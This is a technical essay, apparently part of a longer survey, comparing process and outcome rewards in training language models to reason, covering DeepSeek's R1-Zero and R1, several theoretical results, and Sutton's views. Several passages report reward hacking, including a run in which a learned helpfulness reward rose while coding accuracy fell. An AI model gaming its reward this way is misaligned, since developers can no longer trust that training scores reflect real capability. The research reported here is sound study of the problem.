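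Reward hacking is a danger with any learned judge, whether it scores steps or finished work. For this reason, DeepSeek kept outcome reward models as well as process reward models out of R1-Zero's training. It was therefore avoiding learned judges as much as step-by-step scoring. A checker that could reliably verify individual steps would avoid the hacking problem, though developers would still have to decide what counts as a step.

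DeepSeek also gave up two techniques that seem to fit Sutton's argument well. PPO, the algorithm that Wang and colleagues used with Math-Shepherd, normally trains a value model alongside the policy. Like the value function in Sutton's Go example, this model predicts the final result from an unfinished attempt. Guo and colleagues argue that such predictions are especially difficult for long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. In a test on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when PPO's parameter λ was at its usual value of 0.95. PPO nearly caught up when the team raised λ to 1.0, which makes training rely less on the value model's predictions and more on the final reward.

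The other technique was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepSeek tried because of its success in Go. The team had the model break its answers into parts, searched possible continuations guided by a value model, and trained both models on the results. But a piece of text has far more possible continuations than a board position. Limiting the search could leave the model stuck with mediocre solutions, and the value model was hard to improve. The search could help a trained model answer questions, but the team could not use it to keep improving the model itself.

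So the method that worked for R1-Zero differed in detail from the one that worked for Go. It was cruder, sampling whole attempts in bulk and checking how they ended. Any explicit search had to happen inside the model's own text, as it tried one approach and then another. This is compatible with Sutton's essay, but a developer in 2024 could not have learned from the essay which of the available forms of search and learning to choose.

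### R1-Zero as an instance of the bitter lesson

R1-Zero is very strong evidence for the general-methods reading. DeepSeek gave it hard questions, a way to check the results and a great deal of computation. Nobody wrote solutions for it to imitate during this training, marked its steps or chose between its answers. It went from solving about one AIME problem in six to solving more than three in four. It also learned to reconsider its work, which researchers at OpenAI had been wondering how to bring about in their own models. Methods that used step labels had led the field only two years before, so the order of events matches the one Sutton describes.

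DeepSeek credits Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with showing that outcome rewards could produce long chains of reasoning. Wang was also the first author of Math-Shepherd, published about a year earlier.

Guo and colleagues come close to stating the bitter lesson. They conclude that pretrained models already have considerable potential for complex reasoning, and that realizing it takes hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation rather than large-scale human annotation.

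The choice of pretrained model matters. DeepSeek first tried the same approach on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and they made no meaningful progress on AIME. Their answers became longer but also more repetitive. Only models with at least 32 billion parameters improved substantially. The team attributes the failure to the smaller models' inability to make use of long reasoning. The group-relative calculation also offers a partial explanation, since a model that almost never succeeds has almost nothing to learn from.

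R1-Zero also relied heavily on existing text. Its base model was trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, including many examples of reasoning. Some of the web pages in the training data contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not include on purpose. Reinforcement learning then selected and strengthened useful patterns that the model could already produce. A Go program that learns purely from self-play has no comparable head start. Whether this counts against the general-methods reading depends on how one classifies human-made training data, the same question that arose over human step labels.

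A more basic limitation is that DeepSeek published no run of the same size with step rewards. R1-Zero shows that outcome rewards were sufficient for this kind of reasoning, but we can't tell from it whether good step rewards would have led to a worse model or reached the same result with fewer attempts.

### What DeepSeek added to make R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and at general questions. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages to address these problems.

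1. It fine-tuned the base model on several thousand "cold-start" examples. These began as correct attempts by R1-Zero. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural style, a language model rewrote others in the same way, and people checked the results.
2. It applied reinforcement learning with checkers, as for R1-Zero, and added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language.
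3. It fine-tuned the base model again, on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. The reasoning examples were attempts by the model from the second stage that had reached correct answers. The others covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions.
4. It ran a final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. Checkers supplied the rewards for reasoning problems, and learned reward models supplied them for general requests.

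Guo and colleagues tested the model after every stage. The scores below cover two mathematics competitions, graduate-level science questions (GPQA), programming contests (Codeforces), following explicit instructions (IF-Eval), and how often a model judge preferred its answers on open-ended requests (AlpacaEval).

| | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
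| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Chinese olympiad (CNMO 2024) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPQA | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

R1 never matched R1-Zero's scores on the Chinese olympiad or GPQA. This is consistent with the hypothesis that human-defined reasoning patterns limit a model, but it is weak evidence because the two models' training also differed in other ways. The low scores after the first stage come from a model that had imitated a few thousand examples and had not yet had any reinforcement learning of its own. The second stage then limited attempts to 32,768 tokens, half of what R1-Zero had at the end of its training, and added the language reward. Any of these differences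 could have held R1 back. In programming, R1 ended up far ahead of R1-Zero.

DeepSeek tested the language reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent and mathematics scores held up, but programming scores fell slightly. DeepSeek kept the reward despite the lower scores because people prefer reasoning they can read.

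These additions show that R1 was not trained on final answers alone, but they don't all support the checker reading. The cold-start examples were largely R1-Zero's own reasoning, tidied up, and DeepSeek says it added them mainly for product reasons. The language reward applied to the reasoning rather than the answer, but a program computed it from the whole text, and it did not measure whether any step was sound. The rewards for general requests were a response to the lack of a checker, but the cold-start examples and the language reward were not.

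### Rewards for tasks without a checker

No program can decide whether a poem or a piece of advice is good, so DeepSeek trained a reward model to judge helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of answers to the same request. The preferences came from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than people. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the team used only pairs with a clear average preference. The team also kept preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. DeepSeek trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

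The helpfulness model was an ORM that scored only the final summary a user would read, so that it would not interfere with the reasoning before it. The safety model also considered the reasoning, but gave one verdict on the entire response. DeepSeek therefore did not return to step rewards even where it had no checker.

DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because the team found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. The *Nature* supplement includes a graph of a longer run with the helpfulness reward model. Over about 700 steps, the reward rose while the share of Codeforces problems that the model being trained solved on its first attempt fell.

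The graph supports part of the checker reading. An outcome reward from a learned judge became unreliable within hundreds of steps, while R1-Zero had trained for more than 10,000 steps on rewards from a program. But a PRM is also a learned judge, and DeepSeek reports that its PRMs had the same problem, so the graph doesn't show that step rewards would have fared better. The graph also compares a reward for helpfulness with a test of programming, so it shows that the training damaged another ability, but not how much less helpful the answers became. Even the short final stage had clear benefits, as it coincided with a rise in the AlpacaEval score from 62.1% to 87.6%, though a language model was the judge there too.

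DeepSeek used only mathematics questions with a definite final answer and left out proofs, because their correctness is difficult to determine. Its questions in physics, chemistry and biology were all multiple-choice. Progress was smaller on software engineering, where answers could be checked but only slowly. Testing a repair to a large piece of software takes a long time, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks. R1 solved 49.2% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, while accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 39.2% for V3 to 79.8% for R1.

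Checking answers required a dependable standard, but a model could sometimes apply it as well as a program could. For some of the examples in the third stage, DeepSeek had V3 judge whether an answer was correct by comparing it with a reference answer. Guo and colleagues found this method robust against reward hacking when the correct answer was a phrase or a single sentence, but much less suitable for long-form writing, which has no single correct answer to compare with.

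In their closing remarks, Guo and colleagues expect machines to surpass human abilities by trial and error on any task that a verifier can evaluate, however complex it may be for people. For tasks without a reliable reward, they call scaling pure reinforcement learning "an open challenge". On those tasks, R1 relied on human-annotated examples, followed by only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. This position amounts to accepting the first half of the checker reading, that outcome rewards worked so well because reliable checks were available. For tasks that lack such checks, the team hopes for more robust reward models, but does not suggest that these should judge reasoning step by step.

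## A theorem comparing step rewards with outcome rewards, and its limits

In October 2025, Karpathy argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that a single right-or-wrong verdict gives a model very little to learn from when an attempt runs to thousands of words. If a model makes a hundred attempts at a problem and three succeed, training makes every token of those three more likely, including any wrong turns along the way. Karpathy compared this to "sucking supervision through a straw", and said that a person would review their solution and decide which parts had helped. He still rated reinforcement learning above imitation, because it can find solutions that people might never think of.

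The wrong turns do less damage than this description suggests, because training also uses the failures. In the previous section's example, 4 of 16 attempts were correct, and GRPO gave each correct attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If a pointless detour appears in half of each kind, 2 correct attempts and 6 wrong ones, the advantages sum to about 0 (2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58), so training neither reinforces nor discourages it. If the detour does harm and appears in 1 correct attempt and 9 wrong ones, the sum is about −3.5 and training discourages it. But a pointless detour might by chance appear in 3 correct attempts and 5 wrong ones, and then the sum is +2.3 and training reinforces it. These chance effects average out only over many groups, so Karpathy is right that the signal is noisy and wasteful.

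Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated the waste in Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He counted bits, where one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. If a model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail verdict carries at most this much:

bits per attempt = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

When a model solves a task a quarter of the time, learning whether an attempt succeeded provides about 0.81 bits of information. The amount peaks at one bit when the model succeeds half the time, and falls to 0.08 bits at one success in a hundred. Over an attempt of 10,000 tokens, 0.81 bits is about 0.00008 bits per token. Ord estimates that next-token prediction provides about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training, roughly 37,000 times as much.

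Ord notes that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more valuable than others. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment rarely does. He suspects that when rewards carry little information, models improve greatly at the tasks developers train them on and less at others.

R1-Zero made large gains on AIME from very little feedback on correctness. Each of its 5.3 million attempts was graded right or wrong, which gave at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. However, its base model had already been trained on a vast amount of text.

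Step labels would not close Ord's gap either. If annotators mark a ten-step solution up to its first mistake, there are eleven possible results, which carry at most 3.5 bits. Separate verdicts on all ten steps carry at most 10 bits in total. Step labels might still be worth much more than their bit count suggests, because they locate the error. How many extra attempts a learner needs without them is a mathematical question.

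### Learning step rewards from totals

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) studied tasks with H steps. At each step the learner takes an action a in a state s, and these alone determine the probabilities of the next state. Each action earns a reward, and the rewards in an attempt add up to between 0 and 1. The learner has n attempts by an old policy and can't make new ones. The data include the reward for every step under process supervision, but only the total for each attempt under outcome supervision.

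Recovering the step rewards is like working out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that show only the total. Receipts for many different baskets narrow the prices down. Jia and colleagues start with a set of N candidate reward functions that includes the true one. Using half of the attempts, the learner picks the candidate whose predicted totals have the smallest squared error. It then uses that candidate to fill in the missing step rewards on the other half, and passes the result to any existing algorithm that needs step rewards.

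The difficulty is that a new policy will behave differently from the old one, and the learned rewards may be wrong where the old data are thin. Whether the data are good enough depends on coverage. The coefficient that Jia and colleagues use, C, compares single choices:

C = the largest value, over all steps, states and actions, of (how often the new policy takes this action in this state) / (how often the old policy did)

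A stricter coefficient compares whole attempts, and it can be much larger than C. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options at each, and every attempt passes through the same 20 states. The old policy picks either option with equal probability, and the new one always picks the right option. Each right choice is twice as likely under the new policy, so C is 2, but the complete sequence of right choices is 2²⁰ times as likely, or about a million. An outcome label applies to a whole attempt, so researchers had generally assumed that outcome supervision depends on the larger coefficient.

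The main theorem shows that it depends on the smaller one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

Here J(π) is the policy's true expected total reward, and Ĵ(π) is the estimate based on the learned step rewards. To reduce the error to ε, the learner needs a number of attempts proportional to H³ × C × log(N/δ) / ε². This number grows with the cube of the number of steps, H, rather than exponentially, as in 2²⁰ for 20 steps.

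Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is no harder statistically than process supervision, "up to polynomial factors in horizon" (the number of steps). Their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML omits this qualification. They infer that if step labels do better in experiments, it is probably because current algorithms use outcomes poorly.

### Why errors cannot hide

One objection is that mistakes in the learned rewards can cancel. If the learner overrates one step and underrates another by the same amount, and the two always appear together in the data, every total looks right. A new policy that took the overrated step without the other would get a score that is far too high.

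The central lemma of the proof limits this danger. Suppose every attempt passes through the same state halfway, with two ways into it and two ways out. The learned rewards have errors a₁ and a₂ on the two ways in, and b₁ and b₂ on the two ways out. If the old policy used all four routes and the total reward was correct on each, then a₁ + b₁, a₁ + b₂, a₂ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂ are all zero, so a₁ = a₂ and b₁ = b₂ = −a₁. The learner may rate both ways in 0.1 too high and both ways out 0.1 too low, but the total is still correct on every route, however often the new policy takes it.

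The general argument works in the same way. What happens after a state does not depend on how the attempt got there, so the old policy's data mix different beginnings with different endings. If the error before or after a frequently visited state varied much, the totals would be visibly wrong. States where it does vary must therefore be rare in the old data, and the new policy visits them at most C times as often. Jia and colleagues call the result the change of trajectory measure lemma. If f is the error in the learned total for an attempt, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

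average of f² under the new policy ≤ H³ × C × average of f² under the old policy

In the example with two ways in and two ways out, the learner gets every route right but every step wrong. The theorem guarantees that the learner can find a good policy, but not that it can identify which steps were sound. The PRMs that Zhang and colleagues trained on continuations had a similar weakness.

### Advantages and Q-values as step rewards

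Karpathy told Patel that developers lack a good automatic way to give partial credit, since model judges can be gamed. Jia and colleagues analyse one that needs only outcomes and the ability to restart an attempt from any point. They fix some reference policy μ, and use two quantities:

- The Q-value of an action is the expected final reward if the learner takes that action now and μ makes all later choices.
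- The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the expected final reward if μ makes this choice too.

Suppose μ would solve a problem a quarter of the time from the start. After each of four steps its chance of success is 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 and finally 1. The advantages are +0.25, −0.10, +0.50 and +0.10, so the second step gets a penalty although the attempt succeeds. They add up to 0.75, the final reward minus the initial chance of success. On average this holds for any policy π:

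expected sum of advantages along π's attempts = J(π) − J(μ)

J(μ) is a constant, so the policy with the most total advantage also has the best outcomes. This is true for any reference policy μ, which gives a theoretical basis to the progress rewards proposed in *Rewarding Progress*. The choice of μ still matters in practice. If μ can never finish a problem that another policy has begun, every advantage is zero until the last step, and the step reward is the same as the outcome reward.

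Jia and colleagues prove that Q-values, though they seem a natural substitute, can lead to a worse policy. In their counterexample, the learner first goes left or right, then acts in one of two ways, here called careful and careless. The reference policy goes left and is always careless.

| Path | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, careful | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
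| Left, careless | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Right, careful | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Right, careless | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A learner that maximises the sum of Q-values goes right and ends up with 2/3 instead of 1. The sum counts the expected reward on the right twice, once on arrival and once at the next step. In language models, the same double counting would favour padding. In the four-step attempt above, an extra sentence that leaves the chance of success at 0.9 would add 0.9 to the sum of Q-values and nothing to the sum of advantages.

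Jia and colleagues cite Math-Shepherd, which scores a step by the share of continuations that succeed, as a method that relies on Q-values, a practice they call theoretically incorrect. But training on Math-Shepherd's scores improved small models over a limited run, so the counterexample shows that the practice can fail, not that it always will. The counterexample also doesn't apply when comparing alternative next steps from the same point, because Q-values and advantages rank those steps the same way.

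### The price of doing without step labels

A polynomial factor can still be large. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, derived the exact factor in a closely related setting, where each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. In the worst case, a learner with good coverage needs on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts if it sees only total rewards. The corresponding lower bound with step rewards is H³/ε². Missing step labels therefore add a factor of H that no algorithm can avoid, which means about 100 times as many attempts for a task of 100 steps. Ren and Xie's hard case has only two actions and no randomness in how one state follows another, so the whole difference comes from summing H rewards into one number.

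Step rewards reduce the number of attempts the learner needs but, up to constants, not the number of labels. With step rewards, each attempt needs H labels, so H³ attempts need H⁴ labels. With outcome rewards, each attempt needs one label, so H⁴ attempts also need H⁴ labels. Whether step rewards are worthwhile then depends on whether an extra attempt costs more than a set of step judgements. Cheaper computation favours outcome rewards, as one would expect on the general-methods reading of the bitter lesson.

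This arithmetic applies only when rewards add up across steps. Ren and Xie also considered tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, where the number of attempts can grow like 2^H even with good coverage. For example, to open a combination lock with 20 two-way switches, someone who learns only whether it opened may need hundreds of thousands of tries, while someone who hears a click for each correct switch needs only one. Proofs have this structure too, because one false step makes a proof invalid.

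Pre-training keeps language models away from this worst case. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time completes all of them in about 36% of attempts, so it earns outcome rewards often enough to learn from them. At 50% per step, it would succeed about once in a million attempts. This fits DeepSeek's failure with small base models.

For text, coverage is the weaker part of the theorem. Jia and colleagues note that if each token is an action, the state is everything written so far, and the last state contains the whole attempt. Attempts that begin differently therefore never reach a common state, which makes the favourable coefficient essentially the same as the strict one. If the old policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and the new one should always solve it, C is at least 1,000. If the old policy never solves it, C is infinite. The theorem still holds, but it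 then guarantees little under either kind of supervision, so a developer can't use it to predict whether step labels would help on a very hard problem.

The theorem also concerns a fixed set of attempts, whereas R1-Zero kept producing new ones as it improved. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to learners that gather their own data. It presents an algorithm that again needs only a polynomial number of attempts, provided that a single dataset could cover everything the learner might want to try. But it also describes a two-step problem in which outcome rewards require exponentially more attempts than step rewards as the number of features that determine the reward grows. A learner that gathers its own data can also get stuck collecting uninformative attempts forever if it fits step rewards to the totals before deciding where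 to explore.

### Two horizons

A more pessimistic analysis comes from Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, which treats reasoning chains and factory production lines as the same problem. When a silicon wafer fails its final test, the manufacturer has to work out which of a hundred earlier stages was to blame. Emadi makes three main assumptions:

- One can group texts by their meaning so that the next meaning depends only on the current one.
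- Each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step, leaving at most a fraction η of it, where η is less than 1.
- The learner sees only final verdicts on independent attempts by a fixed policy.

The trace of a step t in the final verdict then shrinks at least as fast as η^(H − t), and the number of attempts needed to detect it grows exponentially with its distance from the end. With n attempts, the learner can reliably judge steps only within this distance of the result:

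critical horizon ≈ ln(n × Δ²) / ln(1/η)

Δ² measures how different the good and the bad step look immediately afterwards. For a million attempts and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps at η = 0.9 and about 32 at η = 0.7. Doubling the number of attempts adds fewer than seven steps at η = 0.9. Emadi argues that sampling many attempts from the same starting point extends the horizon only logarithmically, because their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of parallel attempts is equivalent to at most ten independent ones.

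This does not contradict Jia and colleagues' theorem. Emadi points out that coverage in this model deteriorates exponentially with the number of steps, and the theorem excludes such deterioration. The analysis may also explain why value models that learn from outcomes alone often end up giving nearly the same prediction for all early steps. On Emadi's assumptions, that is the best they can do. DeepSeek's difficulties with its own value model fit this explanation.

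However, the steps that the learner cannot detect often hardly affect the result. By Emadi's figures, the quality of a step 110 steps before the end changes the chance of success by at most about 0.05 percentage points. A developer who wants correct final answers loses very little by misjudging one such step, though the losses from many could add up. The loss also depends on the current policy. A brilliant early idea makes no difference while the model is too weak to use it, and a learner that sees only outcomes may discard it. The barrier is much more serious for someone who needs every step to be valid.

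Emadi proposes occasional checkpoints, spaced evenly if every step degrades the signal equally. But adding up step rewards can reward the wrong thing. A chain of 100 steps, each right 99% of the time, averages 99 correct steps but has only a 37% chance of containing no mistakes. Rewarding the number of correct steps encourages work that is mostly right but still fails.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, describes a different kind of limit. Guo assumes that the number and width of a model's layers limit how much information each reasoning step can carry, and derives a depth of reasoning beyond which accuracy collapses, whatever the training method or amount of data. Guo estimates that depth at 19 to 31 across twelve model architectures, and reports that fine-tuning on worked solutions of ideal length recovered less than four percentage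 points. If so, models would have to pass longer computations to external tools.

If such a ceiling exists, it applies to step rewards and outcome rewards alike, so it doesn't support either reading over the other. R1-Zero is also some evidence against a general ceiling, since outcome training greatly improved a model whose attempts ran to thousands of tokens. The thesis bears on the dispute where it compares the two kinds of supervision for learning to verify a chain of reasoning. Guo finds a gap of order n/log n, which is about 22 for n = 100, before constants. This advantage for step labels is substantial but polynomial, and it is close to the factor of H that Ren and Xie found.

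### Step judgement learned from outcomes

Several teams have tried to obtain step-level scores from outcome labels without sampling continuations. The best-known method is PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. They give each token this score:

score = β × log(probability under the reward model / probability under a reference model)

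The score of an attempt is the sum of its tokens' scores. Training adjusts the reward model so that this sum is high for attempts that pass the checker and low for those that fail. This gives every token a score without anyone labeling steps. PRIME also keeps updating the reward model on the policy's latest attempts, so that it does not become outdated as Math-Shepherd's fixed PRM did. Cui and colleagues reported faster learning than with outcome rewards alone.

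PRIME's scores are much less useful for finding mistakes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called TIPS and compared several judges on ProcessBench, the error-finding test from the Qwen team's comparison. The judges included EurusPRM, a reward model from the PRIME project, and ImplicitPRM, the method EurusPRM builds on.

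| Judge | Source of its training labels | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Continuations | 28.9 |
| EurusPRM, first stage | Outcomes | 34.5 |
| EurusPRM, second stage | Outcomes and a stronger model | 46.6 |
| PRM800K | People | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, only prompted | None | 63.8 |
| The same model with ImplicitPRM | 197,000 outcomes | 41.5 |
| The same model with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 |
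| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, only prompted | None | 60.3 |
| The same model with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 |
| o1-mini, only prompted | None | 87.9 |

TIPS trains a model to judge solutions rather than produce them. The model reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes out its reasoning, marks each paragraph as valid or invalid, and then predicts whether the answer is right. It gets a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO then reinforces the entire response, including step labels that nobody has checked. The idea is that a model that examines the steps carefully will more often be right about the answer.

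A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 3,200 solutions to problems from the MATH training set, outscored all the trained PRMs in the comparison, including one with 72 billion parameters that scored 78.3. Part of its lead over PRM800K comes from its newer base model, which was already ahead before any training. The comparison with ImplicitPRM is fairer, because both methods started from the same model and ImplicitPRM had about sixty times as much data.

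The gain from outcome training depended on the written reasoning. Training raised the model's error-finding score by 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning first, but by only 0.7 when Fan and colleagues had it output labels directly. Two annotators with PhD-level training also checked 60 of the judge's assessments. The judge had correctly located the first error in 47 of them, and correctly explained it in 38 of those 47.

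Fan and colleagues offer an information-theoretic explanation. In words, their bound is:

information about the steps in the judge's reasoning ≥ difficulty of judging the answer at a glance − uncertainty left by the judge's mistakes − uncertainty about the answer that remains once every step label is known

Suppose half of the solutions are correct and a glance at a solution gives no information about whether it is correct, so the first term is 1 bit. A judge that is wrong 10% of the time reduces the bound by 0.47 bits. If the answer is right exactly when every step is valid, the last term is zero, and the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If half a bit of uncertainty about the answer remains once the step labels are known, the lower bound falls to 0.03 bits.

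The bound is weaker than it looks. Under that guarantee, a judge who knows only that a solution is wrong also knows that at least one of its steps is bad, and the bound doesn't require the judge to know which. The evidence that outcome training teaches a model to locate errors therefore comes from experiments, and it didn't work for every model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at predicting whether answers were right, but its error-finding improved only briefly and then declined. Fan and colleagues suspect that it had found a shortcut to the verdict. Models that already tended to check solutions step by step did not have this problem.

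*Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) went further and argued that training a model to solve problems also teaches it to judge steps. It found that the two abilities develop together, but that models approved many of their own flawed solutions to the hardest problems. Fan and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problem solving with ordinary outcome rewards. Its accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 53.3% to 55.8%, while its error-finding score fell from 63.8 to 62.8. TIPS left AIME accuracy unchanged and raised the error-finding score by 13.9 points. These results show that one ability can improve without the other, but they come from a single small model that had already had extensive training, so they do not rule out that much longer runs produce both.

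Better error-finding also barely improved answer selection. When the Thinking model picked the best of eight solutions, it was right 72.8% of the time before TIPS and 73.3% afterwards, compared with 67.8% for majority vote. Fan and colleagues did not use the judge to train a solver, a use that led to reward hacking with earlier PRMs.

### Step signals as a product of outcomes

These results weaken the link between step rewards and human knowledge. PRIME, TIPS, fitting rewards to totals and measuring advantages with rollouts all use computation to turn final verdicts into step-level signals. As with Math-Shepherd's labels, a return to step rewards of this kind would fit the bitter lesson, so it would not by itself count against the general-methods reading. Whether a return did count against that reading would depend on where step rewards returned and what they were made from.

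The main point of the checker reading still holds, because all these methods, like Math-Shepherd, need outcomes that someone or something can judge reliably. A wrong verdict on an outcome also does more harm here than in ordinary outcome training, because it corrupts the step signal too. If a solution reaches the right total through a false step, as in Uesato and colleagues' face-mask example, TIPS would reward a judge for approving the answer and give it no incentive to object to the step.

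A judge trained this way might still be useful on tasks that have no checker, if it learned to recognise bad reasoning in general. Fan and colleagues found some evidence that this ability transfers to harder problems. Their best judge, trained on MATH, scored 83.5 and 80.0 on two sets of olympiad-level solutions. But those problems also have definite answers, and the gains were much smaller on agent tasks, where a bad step is less closely tied to failure.

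## Sutton's own view, and the human work that remains in tasks and checkers

Sutton has commented on language models several times since DeepSeek released R1, and he accepts them only in part as an instance of the bitter lesson. His most favourable remarks are in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 essay he wrote with David Silver, a former student known for the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI is moving from systems that mostly imitated people to systems that learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system. For ordinary mathematical reasoning they cite R1, quoting DeepSeek on the "power and beauty of reinforcement learning".

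They put step labels on the other side, and describe the work of Lightman and colleagues as reinforcing steps that match human examples. This isn't quite accurate, because the labellers judged whether steps were correct without a model solution to match, and nobody trained the solver on their labels. But the labels do fit the essay's main complaint about "human prejudgement", in which an expert judges what a system did without waiting to see the results, so the system can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues. A grounded reward measures the results, such as a student's exam scores or the strength of a new material. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by reporting how a cake tasted after eating it rather than predicting the taste from the recipe.

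R1-Zero fits this distinction less neatly than the essay suggests. Among the methods of the human-data era, Silver and Sutton also list training on reasoning that reaches the correct answer "as determined by human experts". DeepSeek's answer matcher, which compared answers with a reference, did something very similar. Silver and Sutton warn that a system trained to match expert answers may inherit the experts' mistakes, as one built a thousand years ago might have explained physics in theistic terms. The warning matters little for competition problems, whose answers follow from the question, but more in fields where expert opinion is the only standard for a correct answer. Code tests are closer to what they mean by grounding, because the tests run the program.

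### Sutton's interviews

In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that language models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

Dwarkesh Patel objected that reinforcement learning had already taken language models to gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asked why the approach could not extend to other fields. Sutton replied, "The math problems are different." He argued that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is like planning, and that the model gets a definite goal, to find the proof. But a system can learn how the physical world responds only by acting in it. Sutton therefore treats the success in mathematics as a special case, and his view is closer to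 the checker reading than one might expect.

Patel also suggested starting with a language model and adding experience. Sutton said that nothing rules this out in principle, but that researchers who start from human knowledge become locked into it and lose to more scalable methods. He admitted that he was speculating about why. In Go, AlphaZero learned without human games and was stronger than AlphaGo, which started from them. This supports Sutton's claim about the result but not his explanation, because DeepMind built both systems, so its researchers had not become locked in.

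For long tasks, Sutton recommends learning from predictions of success as well as from the outcome. Patel asked him how an AI could learn to build a company when the payoff might take ten years. Sutton's answer was temporal difference learning, one of the techniques he is known for, in which the learner keeps updating a prediction of its eventual success. If signing a customer raises the predicted chance of success from 2% to 5%, the increase immediately rewards the actions that led to it. This is a process reward computed from the learner's own predictions. R1-Zero was trained without one because DeepSeek had found value models hard to train on long reasoning. Sutton also addressed the worry that a single reward carries too little information. He said that an agent learns from everything it observes by finding out what its actions lead to, but a model working through a mathematics problem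 alone has very little to observe.

By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast interview with both founders, he called language models a positive example of the bitter lesson because they let developers use enormous computation, and a negative one because the internet is finite. When the interviewer Sonya Huang asked whether synthetic data, which developers generate with programs or models, could make up for that limit, Sutton called that "a big mistake".

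Javed objected that someone has to decide which synthetic data is good, and asked who would generate it if the engineers at the big laboratories all went on vacation. Huang suggested that training results could show which dataset was better. Javed answered that people would still have to work out what to generate. A developer would need experts in echolocation to produce data for a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat, but not if the drone learned from its own flights.

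Sutton objected that a synthetic world is too small. He and Javed hold the big world hypothesis, that the world is massively more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. Any agent must therefore rely on rough approximations and keep correcting them for the part of the world it is in. Huang pointed to self-driving cars trained mainly in simulation. Javed asked how many engineers had built and repeatedly corrected the simulator. He wants agents to learn from "simulators they make themselves".

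These objections mostly don't apply to R1-Zero. People chose its problems, but it generated its own attempts, and arithmetic works the same way in training as anywhere else. Sutton said something similar about Go and formal mathematics, where we already know what each move does. The objections apply much more to the simulated offices and websites where developers now train agents.

Sutton and Javed are promoting an alternative, and Javed concedes that it would perform worse at first. They accept more of current practice than their criticism suggests. Javed is fine with pre-training and the training that follows it, but objects that the model stops learning once people use it. Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", though in practice they have been enemies.

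### Karpathy's reply

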